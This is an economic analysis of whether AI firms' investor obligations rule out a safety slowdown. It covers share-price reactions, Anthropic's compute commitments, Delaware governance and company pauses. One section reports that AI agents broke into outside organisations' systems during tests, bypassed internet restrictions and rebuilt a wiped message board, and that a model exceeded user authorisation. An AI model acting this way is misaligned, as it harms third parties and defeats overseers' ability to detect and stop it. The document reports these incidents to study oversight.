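National accounts are a poor guide to who would object to a slowdown. Adjusting for imports makes the United States look less dependent on AI and its foreign suppliers look more dependent. It also attributes more of the loss from a slowdown to countries that would have little say in an American rule.

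### Construction now and productivity later

Everything so far concerns money people spend because they expect AI to be valuable. The larger hope is that AI will raise productivity, the amount people produce in an hour of work, but there is much less evidence for that.

Experiments consistently find that people do particular tasks faster with AI. To test whether these gains raise productivity more broadly, Soto and colleagues grouped American industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, than in the rest. But the trend in each group has stayed much the same over time, so there is no clear sign that AI has changed it. One explanation is that writing code faster doesn't make a company more productive if the delay is in testing the code or finding customers. Another is that most firms still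 use AI only lightly, and firms took years to reorganise around earlier technologies such as electricity.

Soto and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a construction boom better than a broad economic transformation. Slok, whose estimate of AI's contribution to growth is among the highest, also says that AI has not yet visibly raised productivity. In February, Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026), a forecasting firm, saw tentative signs of a small boost to productivity.

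Forecasts of AI's eventual effect on productivity growth differ by a factor of ten. Among those compared by the Economic Policy Institute, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.15 percentage points a year over a decade, and Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5 points, or about 1 after allowing for other technology that AI would displace. If a slowdown delayed all of these gains by two years, output would be about 0.3 per cent lower than otherwise on Acemoglu's forecast and 3 per cent lower on Goldman Sachs's 1.5-point forecast. A 3 per cent loss is far larger than any loss from reduced data centre construction. That estimate is probably too high for a limit on new frontier models alone, because firms would keep learning to use the models they already have.

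Selling AI services adds to growth separately from construction and higher productivity. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that sales from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as investment in them does now. They calculate that a rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year, with running costs of about $0.2 million, so it pays for itself within a year at those prices.

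This assumes that customers use every chip all the time and pay the advertised price. AI developers are among the biggest renters, and they pay partly with capital from investors who expect rapid progress. If those investors lost confidence, rents could fall just when the owners of data centres most needed the income.

### An investment bust and a capability slowdown

The forecasts of a retreat describe an investment bust, which starts when investors or lenders decide that data centres will not earn enough. Orders for chips and buildings then fall, but researchers still have the equipment already installed, and models can keep improving for some time.

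A capability slowdown like the one Amodei and Altman propose limits research but leaves existing models on sale. It would therefore not directly reduce demand for AI services, which Capital Economics' mild forecast depends on. A moratorium on data centres would be much closer to a bust because it would stop construction.

A slowdown in AI research can still reduce investment. A developer that does less research can use the spare chips to serve customers, and may then order fewer new chips. More importantly, investors may expect lower profits, and Chinn lists a change in "the perceived policy environment" among the factors that could bring down share prices. An investment bust would also slow research by cutting its funding, but nothing would oblige developers to spend the extra time on safety.

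The loss a slowdown would cause also depends on its timing. If Capital Economics is right that AI investment will fall in 2028 anyway, some of the losses that followed a limit in 2027 would have happened without it. The limit would therefore reduce growth by less than the boom's whole contribution, though voters and investors might still blame it for all of the losses.

A bust and a capability slowdown also call for different remedies. A bust mainly reduces spending, which governments know how to replace. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates, or raise them fewer than the two or three times that most of the banks' economists expect over the coming months, and Congress can send money to households. Neither can replace the productivity gains that better models would have brought. A capability slowdown that left investment intact would do little harm to growth in its first year, but the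 harm would build up as improvements arrived late.

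## How share prices reacted to calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September 2026, when stock exchanges were closed, and Altman and Musk backed it the same weekend. Trading on Monday 14 September is therefore a natural experiment. If investors thought a slowdown would cut the profits of AI firms, as the incompatibility argument assumes, shares in companies that depend on AI should have fallen that day.

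### What an event study measures

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed the value of a company. They work out what return its shares would probably have had without the news, judging by how those shares usually move with the whole market, and subtract it from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

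Here *a* is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat, and *b* is how strongly it responds to the market. On 14 September the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, fell 5.86 per cent, and the S&P 500, which tracks 500 large American companies, fell 0.48 per cent. If *a* is zero and chip shares usually move twice as much as the market, their expected fall was 0.96 per cent and their abnormal return was −4.9 per cent.

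The method assumes that the news was a surprise, that investors had absorbed it by the close, and that nothing else happened that day to affect those shares in particular. It also requires a comparison with ordinary days, because a 4.9 per cent move means little for shares that often move that much. Chip shares also tend to move together, so falls in ten of them are closer to one observation than to ten independent ones.

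### Closing prices on 14 September

Shares of chip companies and of investors in AI developers fell the most. Most of the closing figures below for individual chip makers come from a Korean report, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026). The others come from two news agency reports, the Associated Press's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

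| Share or index | Connection with AI | Change at the close | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Choe |
| Marvell | Data centre chips | −7.3% | 정 |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Chip companies | −5.9% | 정 |
| Intel | Processors | −5.6% | 정 |
| Broadcom | AI and network chips | −4.8% | 정 |
| AMD | AI chips and processors | −4.4% | 정 |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% | 정 |
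| Kospi (South Korea) | Samsung and SK Hynix | −3.3% | Choe |
| S&P 500 technology sector | Includes Nvidia and Microsoft | −1.7% | Xinhua |
| S&P 500 communication services sector | Includes Alphabet and Meta | +2.8% | Xinhua |

Most of the large companies that buy the chips did better. On Monday morning Alphabet, which owns Google, was up almost 2 per cent, Microsoft 1.6 per cent and Meta 1.4 per cent, while Amazon was down about 1.6 per cent (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). These are morning prices, but the rise in the communication services sector suggests that Alphabet and Meta kept their gains until the close.

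Share prices mostly leave out the companies that would slow their research, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public. Shares in SpaceX, which had, fell by 2 per cent. SoftBank's shares are the nearest thing to a market price for OpenAI, but Altman had also said that weekend that OpenAI would probably put off its share sale until 2027, which would delay a large payout to SoftBank even if research continued at full speed.

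### Why suppliers fell more than their customers

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop adding data centres and rely on those they already had. He compared this with Amazon building fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged. Suppose a cloud company generates $100 billion a year in cash from its operations and spends $90 billion of it on data centres. If it cut that spending by a third, it would have $40 billion left instead of $10 billion, and its suppliers would lose $30 billion in orders.

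The same split had appeared in reverse on 22 June. Alphabet fell 6 per cent during the day and Amazon 4.8 per cent on worries about their spending, while the memory maker Micron rose 5.8 per cent. The fund manager David Wagner distinguished companies "receiving the checks" from those "writing the checks" (Khaleej Times, *US tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow*, 2026).

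Some investors thought a slower pace would help the industry as a whole. Wagner said in September that lower capital expenditure would reduce profits but probably improve free cash flow, the cash left after investment, and that in some ways the market had wanted this (김, *뉴욕증시, AI 감속론에 반도체주 급락…3대 지수 동반 하락*). Before trading opened, Billy Leung of the fund company Global X said he expected spending on chips and power to continue over a longer period, with more time to earn money from what companies had already built (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact*, 2026). Max Kettner of the bank HSBC called the fears "overblown" and thought slower building could eventually make AI companies more profitable (Bloomberg, *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers*, 2026).

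The cloud companies matter to how long a slowdown could last because they are running short of cash. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are likely to spend more than $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027 and increasingly have to borrow or sell shares to pay for them, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Credible safeguards might also make long-term projects easier to finance, since lenders who fear a disaster or a sudden ban will want a higher return. The rise in Alphabet's and Meta's share prices is weak support for this, because lower spending explains it just as well and the safeguards were still only promises.

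### What investors were afraid of

An expected fall in chip orders best explains the pattern. It accounts for the split between suppliers and customers, and for the heavy losses at Applied Materials, which sells machines to chip factories. Applied Materials, Marvell and the chip designer Arm lost between 7.1 and 9.7 per cent, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). Software shares also rose, including Autodesk by 7.8 per cent and Intuit by 5.5 per cent. Investors had earlier sold them for fear of competition from AI, so the gains suggest that some now expected AI to improve more slowly.

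APA attributed part of the earlier fall in Asia to calls for regulation. A rule against building data centres would hurt the same suppliers as a voluntary slowdown, so share prices do not show which of the two investors feared. But investors who feared a rule on the use of AI should have sold the cloud companies too. President Trump's rejection of the proposal made American regulation less likely, so shares might have fallen further without it.

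Investors may instead have reacted to the danger that Amodei described. Shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose between 12 and 14 per cent, which is consistent with a fear of attacks by AI agents. Fear of a larger catastrophe should have lowered nearly all share prices, but more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, so there is no sign in these prices that investors expected the economy to collapse.

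The fall could also have been partly noise. Chip shares had already lost 14 per cent since early June, as Burgess and colleagues noted, and large swings were common. Micron fell 13.3 per cent one day in June and rose 9.9 per cent on the next trading day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More swings for AI stocks drag Wall Street back* (2026). Still, Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that the chip index was on course that morning for its worst day since 1 July. A fall that large happens about once in ten weeks, so its timing on the first trading day after the essay is unlikely to be a coincidence.

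Other news affected prices that day. Oil rose after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, and traders saw about a 90 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates two days later. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences the return investors require from shares, briefly passed 5 per cent but ended the day at 4.98 per cent, up from 4.96 on Friday. For the $200 share described earlier, with a required return of 10 per cent and expected growth of 5 per cent, a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the required return lowers the price by only 0.4 per cent. Interest rates and oil also cannot easily explain why Autodesk rose by about as much as Marvell fell.

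### The following week

On Tuesday 15 September 2026, the S&P 500 lost another 0.4 per cent and the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, lost 0.8 per cent. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 9/15/2026* (2026) attributed the losses to bond yields and oil. The Nasdaq still rose 0.7 per cent over the week, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, lost 1.7 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026).

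The Nasdaq closed at a record on 21 September, a week after the sell-off. The chip index rose by 4.3 per cent, AMD by about 10 per cent and Intel by 12.2 per cent. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* reported that investors pointed to signs that AI spending was still growing, and that bond yields and oil prices had fallen.

Share prices may have recovered because investors decided that there would be no slowdown, not because they had stopped minding one. By then both Trump and the Chinese government had rejected the plan. Luria had doubted from the start that a slowdown would happen, because no developer had announced a moratorium on training, and said that "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, also doubted that AI investment would slow drastically, but he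 still called the proposal a new and significant risk for chip companies, because they already needed a very favourable outlook for construction to meet expectations.

### Larger falls with other causes

Chip shares have fallen more on doubts about whether AI spending will be profitable than on calls for a slowdown. Even after rebounding 8.4 per cent on 30 July 2026, a leading chip index was down 21 per cent for the month and on course for its worst month since 2008, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Poised for Best Day Since April 2025*. Two days earlier, it had dropped 6 per cent during trading on worries about the AI boom, according to Bloomberg's *Chipmakers Sink as Wall Street Rotation Powers On*. No proposal for a slowdown had prompted that drop.

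Chip shares had fallen earlier because of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model rivalled leading American ones and seemed to need far less computing power. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value, or nearly $600 billion, and the Philadelphia index fell by about 9 per cent. DeepSeek had made AI progress look cheaper, while Amodei was asking for it to slow down, but both made investors think that developers might buy fewer chips. Chip shares therefore respond to expected spending on chips, which depends only partly on the pace of AI progress.

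| Day | What worried investors | Nvidia | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheaper model | −17% | −3.1% |
| 28 April 2026 | OpenAI missing its targets for users and revenue | −1.6% | −0.9% |
| 14 September 2026 | Calls for a slowdown | −3.4% | −0.6% |
| 22 October 2026 | Borrowing costs and high share prices | −4.4% | −2.6% |

The April figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Sinking AI stocks and rising oil prices weigh on Wall Street* (2026). The Nasdaq fell slightly more after a newspaper reported that one developer had missed its targets than after three chief executives asked for slower progress. The October figures, from the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026), are part of a longer decline. Shares in CoreWeave, which borrows to buy Nvidia's chips and rents them out, fell 10.1 per cent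 on 22 October. Meta's shares fell 7 per cent after it reported lower profit than analysts expected and announced plans to sell a new class of shares.

AI shares then rallied. The Nasdaq reached 26,478 on 27 October, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 10/27/2026* (2026), then fell about 5 per cent in four trading days. On 29 October Alphabet fell by more than 12 per cent, its worst day on record, after it reported a larger drain on its cash and disappointing search growth. The Los Angeles Times' *More drops for AI and tech stocks overshadow gains* (2026) linked the wider decline to growing doubt that data centres would earn enough to justify their cost.

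Ordinary doubts about profit have therefore moved AI shares at least as much as the fear of a slowdown, and for longer. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets one day of slowdown news against the worst days of many months. Which shares fell is more informative than how far they fell. In September, shares in most of the large chip buyers rose while those of their suppliers fell, but in October buyers such as Meta and Alphabet fell heavily too. Investors seem to have expected a slowdown to hurt mainly the suppliers, whereas doubts about profit threaten the whole industry.

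### How much an actual slowdown would cost

The fall on 14 September shows that investors' expectations are sensitive to the pace of AI, but it does not measure the cost of a slowdown, because nobody had imposed one. The size of the fall depends on both how much more likely a slowdown had become and how much it would cost. If the essay raised the perceived chance of a slowdown by 10 percentage points, a fall of 5.86 per cent implies that chip shares would lose about 59 per cent of their value in one. If it raised the chance by 50 points, the implied loss is about 12 per cent.

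The fall also does not show what kind of slowdown investors had in mind. If the $200 share's dividend stops growing for one year and then resumes growing at 5 per cent, the share loses 4.5 per cent of its value. If growth stops for two years, it loses 8.7 per cent. The September fall is therefore about as large as a delay of just over a year would cause if investors were certain of it, but a small chance of a collapse in chip orders would produce the same fall.

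An actual rule could move prices in either direction. Investors who already allow for some chance of a strict limit would bid up chip shares if governments adopted a mild one, so a rise would not mean that the limit cost nothing.

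## What AI firms owe investors and what they did when safety required delay

Anthropic's shareholders could lose a great deal in a slowdown without the company closing, but Anthropic has to pay its suppliers whatever happens to its shares. How long a developer could keep paying its suppliers if its sales stopped growing is therefore a better test of its dependence on growth than a fall in its share price.

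### What Anthropic owes and what it holds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion went to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares closed 17 per cent above the IPO price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

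Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, against $2.5 billion a year earlier. It grew by 145 per cent in the second quarter and 45 per cent in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic has made a net loss every year since its founding, but Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as showing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He also cites a Bloomberg report that its adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent in the third quarter.

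Published totals for what Anthropic has agreed to spend on compute vary with what they include.

- Yeni Şafak counts at least $417 billion since late 2025, which Anthropic must pay whatever its business conditions, and adds that the total could nearly double with contracts that are still planned or that Anthropic can cancel.
- The Wall Street Journal counted $475 billion over the next decade, most of it impossible to cancel, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* relayed.
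- The highest figure, $900.9 billion in infrastructure commitments, is from the prospectus as cited by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

Some of these payments are due soon. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is roughly $37 billion a year, about twice the rate Anthropic was paying for all its compute in the first half of 2026. Its agreement with Amazon, for at least $110 billion, is spread over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Because much of this spending is fixed, Anthropic warns investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of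 default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

This danger is probably some years away, based on a rough calculation. Anthropic held $131 billion before the share sale and would have about $210 billion afterwards. Suppose revenue stays at the third quarter's rate of $67 billion a year, compute costs $80 billion a year, and everything else costs $30 billion, about half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending at an annual rate. The company would then spend $43 billion a year more than it took in, and its cash would last almost five years. If compute cost $120 billion a year because more of the bills fell due early, the cash would last two and a half years. If revenue also halved, it would last less than two years, about the length of the slowdown Amodei has in mind.

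### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI is still private, so it does not have to publish audited accounts. Most recent figures for its finances therefore rest on unnamed sources. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on such sources in September, seven weeks after other reports put annual recurring revenue at just over $40 billion. This measure projects the current rate of sales over a year, so one unusually good month can raise it a lot.

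In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's compute commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, two and a half times even the higher revenue figure, though OpenAI may have changed its plans since. Without published accounts, outsiders cannot tell how much of these commitments OpenAI could cancel, how much it has borrowed, or how large its losses will be. If OpenAI holds less cash than Anthropic relative to its bills, it would need new investors sooner in a slowdown.

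Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are in a stronger position because advertising, software, shopping and ordinary cloud services bring them money whether or not AI improves. The four reported a combined total of roughly $550 billion in cash from operations for their 2025 financial years. That no longer covers their planned capital spending, which was about $725 billion for 2026 according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). They could stop borrowing by building less, an option that a developer with fixed compute contracts doesn't have.

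Amazon and Google are both shareholders in Anthropic and suppliers to it, so they would lose money if it defaulted. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives. Amazon and Google therefore have a reason to renegotiate contracts with a struggling developer instead of forcing it to close.

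### What a year's delay costs

Chips lose value as they age, so a delay costs their owner more than the wait alone. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that last five years, and its investors require a return of 10 per cent a year. If the chips earn *x* at the end of each year after running costs, *x* must satisfy

100 = *x* × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁵).

The bracket comes to 3.79, so the chips must earn $26.4 billion a year.

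If income starts a year late while the chips age, the first-year term drops out and the bracket falls to 2.88. The chips must then earn $34.7 billion in each of the four remaining years, nearly a third more than the original $26.4 billion. If customers will pay only the original amount, the investors' return falls from 10 per cent a year to about 1.6 per cent.

Such a loss would occur only if the chips stood idle. Under a limit on research or on the release of new models, the owner could still use them to serve customers with existing models, which would reduce the loss considerably.

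| Income in the first year, as a share of $26.4 billion | Income needed in each of the next four years |
|---|---|
| None | $34.7 billion |
| Half | $30.5 billion |
| Four fifths | $28.0 billion |
| All | $26.4 billion |

If a firm delays a release, how much revenue its existing models can bring in depends on what customers can buy elsewhere. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic would not necessarily lose that share of its sales without a new release, since many customers moved to the newer models simply because it offered them. If no developer released anything better, most customers would probably keep using what they had.

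If Anthropic held back alone, its customers could switch to a rival. Even a common rule would only partly protect Anthropic's sales if the rule left out open models, which anyone can download and run. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that these trail closed models by about four months. The Chinese company Moonshot already sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September. A developer that sold the same amount of service at prices a fifth lower would be in the table's four-fifths row for a one-year delay, and worse off if low prices lasted.

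### What directors may and must do

Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, gives the directors of an ordinary company wide discretion to weigh safety against profit, despite the common belief that they must put profit first. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not overturn a decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and no personal interest in it. A board can therefore delay a product because it fears lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers. Anthropic warns investors of similar risks in its prospectus, saying that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

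This discretion has limits. In a 2010 case about the website craigslist, a Delaware court refused to let directors use a takeover defence to protect a policy that openly rejected making money for shareholders. Directors who sell a company must usually take the best price. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's very high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner. But directors can also breach their duties by neglecting safety. In 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. Shareholders enforce these duties, often by suing on the company's behalf.

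Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and its directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. These duties make it legally safer for directors to choose a costly delay, but do not require them to. Under Delaware's statute, a balancing decision is lawful if the directors are informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. A board could meet that standard whether it delayed a model or released it.

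Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which for Anthropic is about 24,000 shares at the offer price. People harmed by AI who don't own shares have to sue on other legal grounds. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is already suing Anthropic and other developers, claiming that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic, so there is little evidence of how directors or courts would handle an expensive conflict.

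Anthropic added a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in its success. The Trust holds a special share that earns nothing but lets it choose directors. According to Ortutay, the Trust elects three of the seven directors, and ordinary shareholders, including the founders, elect another three. The Trust also nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control must approve the appointment and any removal.

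The Trust can therefore put pressure on Anthropic's management, but it cannot order a pause. Gadinis points out that it has no say over everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, though it will gain control once enough founders have left. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presented the Trust as the company's main innovation beyond the ordinary public benefit form. At that time, the company could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of shareholders that had held large enough stakes for long enough, but no regulator or member of the public could.

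The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes the company for giving public shareholders no say in how it is run. Their lack of a say is partly an advantage for a slowdown, because impatient shareholders cannot vote the founders out for delaying a model. They can still sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and lowers the value of its employees' shares.

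OpenAI's structure gives public officials a larger role. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The attorneys general supervise the Foundation and can act if it breaks these terms. However, the Foundation and the company had nearly the same directors in 2025, and the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company, so it had much more to lose from a delay than Anthropic's trustees do.

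### What the companies paused

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three such incidents, and later a fourth. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

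OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's August pauses in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar step. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on its September pause. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's account of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

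| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What it still sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Existing models |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Existing models, then GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside tests of hacking skills | Several weeks for the environments | Existing Claude models |
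| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No end date announced | Models already released |
| OpenAI, September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic, before its listing | Initial training of a new frontier model, to guard against theft | More than a month | Existing Claude models |

These cases contradict the strongest form of the incompatibility argument, that a developer with investors cannot stop at all. OpenAI was preparing its most important product of the year when it paused in August. Idle chips alone could have made the pause expensive. Under the assumptions of the chip example, leaving $100 billion of chips idle for two weeks loses about $1 billion in income, although OpenAI could have used some of its chips to serve customers.

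OpenAI probably made the largest sacrifice when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, because this delayed a product customers would have paid for. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. But OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol while it withheld Astra, so it still had something new to sell. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

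Investors kept offering money. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) described talks to raise at least $30 billion. OpenAI had been valued at $852 billion in March. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus about the month lost to security work and warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. It still sold its shares above the $70 to $78 range it had first proposed. Evidently, a leading developer can delay for a few weeks, for a reason investors can understand, and still raise money.

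It is much less clear that investors would accept a year's delay. All the known pauses were short or had no announced length, and most followed an incident or a failed test. In such cases pausing serves both safety and profit, since a company whose agents attack strangers can expect to be sued and lose customers. Pacing would require a developer to hold back work even when it seems safe enough by the developer's own tests, because the industry as a whole is moving too fast for anyone to be sure, and no developer has done that yet.

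### When Anthropic gave way to competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company gave up this promise without giving up any product or sales, and the change has no end date.

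The change can be defended as honest about the limits of one company's restraint, since a pause by one developer may do little good if less careful rivals carry on. But the exception covers close races, where the promise would have mattered most. A company in a close race needs a firm commitment to make it wait, because it has more to lose by waiting than a company far ahead. OpenAI had made a similar exception earlier, in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

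Anthropic's conduct after Amodei's essay fits the new policy. The company had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in June, so it was already preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. Within a week of the essay, three unnamed sources said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its listing to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay. Amodei had never promised to stop releasing models, so the launch broke no commitment, but it shows that his call for common restraint did little to change what the company did alone.

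Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will pace its progress only if the industry does so together. On the day of the listing, Amodei made what sounds like a stronger promise. According to Hindustan Times, he said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. The two positions are compatible if he meant that Anthropic would hold back a particular model it thought unsafe, without slowing down in general. They conflict if its models become unsafe to develop further while a rival is close behind, because the February policy then lets Anthropic continue.

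### Who inside a company can stop it

A promise to wait also requires someone with the power to keep it. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while stopping can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. Evaluators who can only warn and employees who can only ask for a delay do not have control in this sense.

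The OpenAI incident shows why detecting a problem matters as much as having the authority to stop work. Engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI then rebuilt the service that its agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another board within days of the tests restarting. A manager with full power to stop the work would have had little reason to use it in May, and could have believed that the rebuild and wipe had solved the problem.

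Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to answer three questions publicly: who inside the company can block a decision and who is accountable for approving it, who outside the company checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They also set four requirements for an acceptable answer.

1. A named person who owns the decision.
2. The date on which the arrangement took or will take effect.
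3. A number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.
4. A stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that it has done neither.

Amodei personally made a pledge on the day of the listing, but its reported wording includes no number and no tested stop. OpenAI went further with its August pauses, because it did stop and gave a date for restarting its largest run. Its September pause was broader, but OpenAI said only that it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which gives outsiders nothing to measure.

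Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal begins with publication because one company can do that without waiting for the others or revealing what its models can do. They also want each developer to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If building took three months and proper checking took five, the gap would be visible before release. Contracts that let an outsider stop the work would come later, followed by laws. To support the proposal, they examine fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that any Toyota production worker can pull to halt the line, and find that almost all began as a single rule adopted by one party.

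Such examples show that small rules can grow, but they may make growth look more likely than it is, because small rules that never grew are easy to forget. Publication does not require anyone to slow down, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore places little burden on developers but might also achieve little, since a developer could publish every decision and go on racing. Its main use would be to make a broken promise easier to detect.

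The claim that investors' money will prevent companies from slowing down is overstated. It is based largely on Anthropic's compute agreements, which The Information estimated at up to $517 billion over the eleven months to August 2026. Even on fairly bad assumptions, Anthropic's cash could cover a year or more without growth, and its founders have enough votes to resist impatient shareholders. The claim is more plausible for a developer with less cash, or for a slowdown much longer than any yet tried.

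## How governments have weighed growth against restraint

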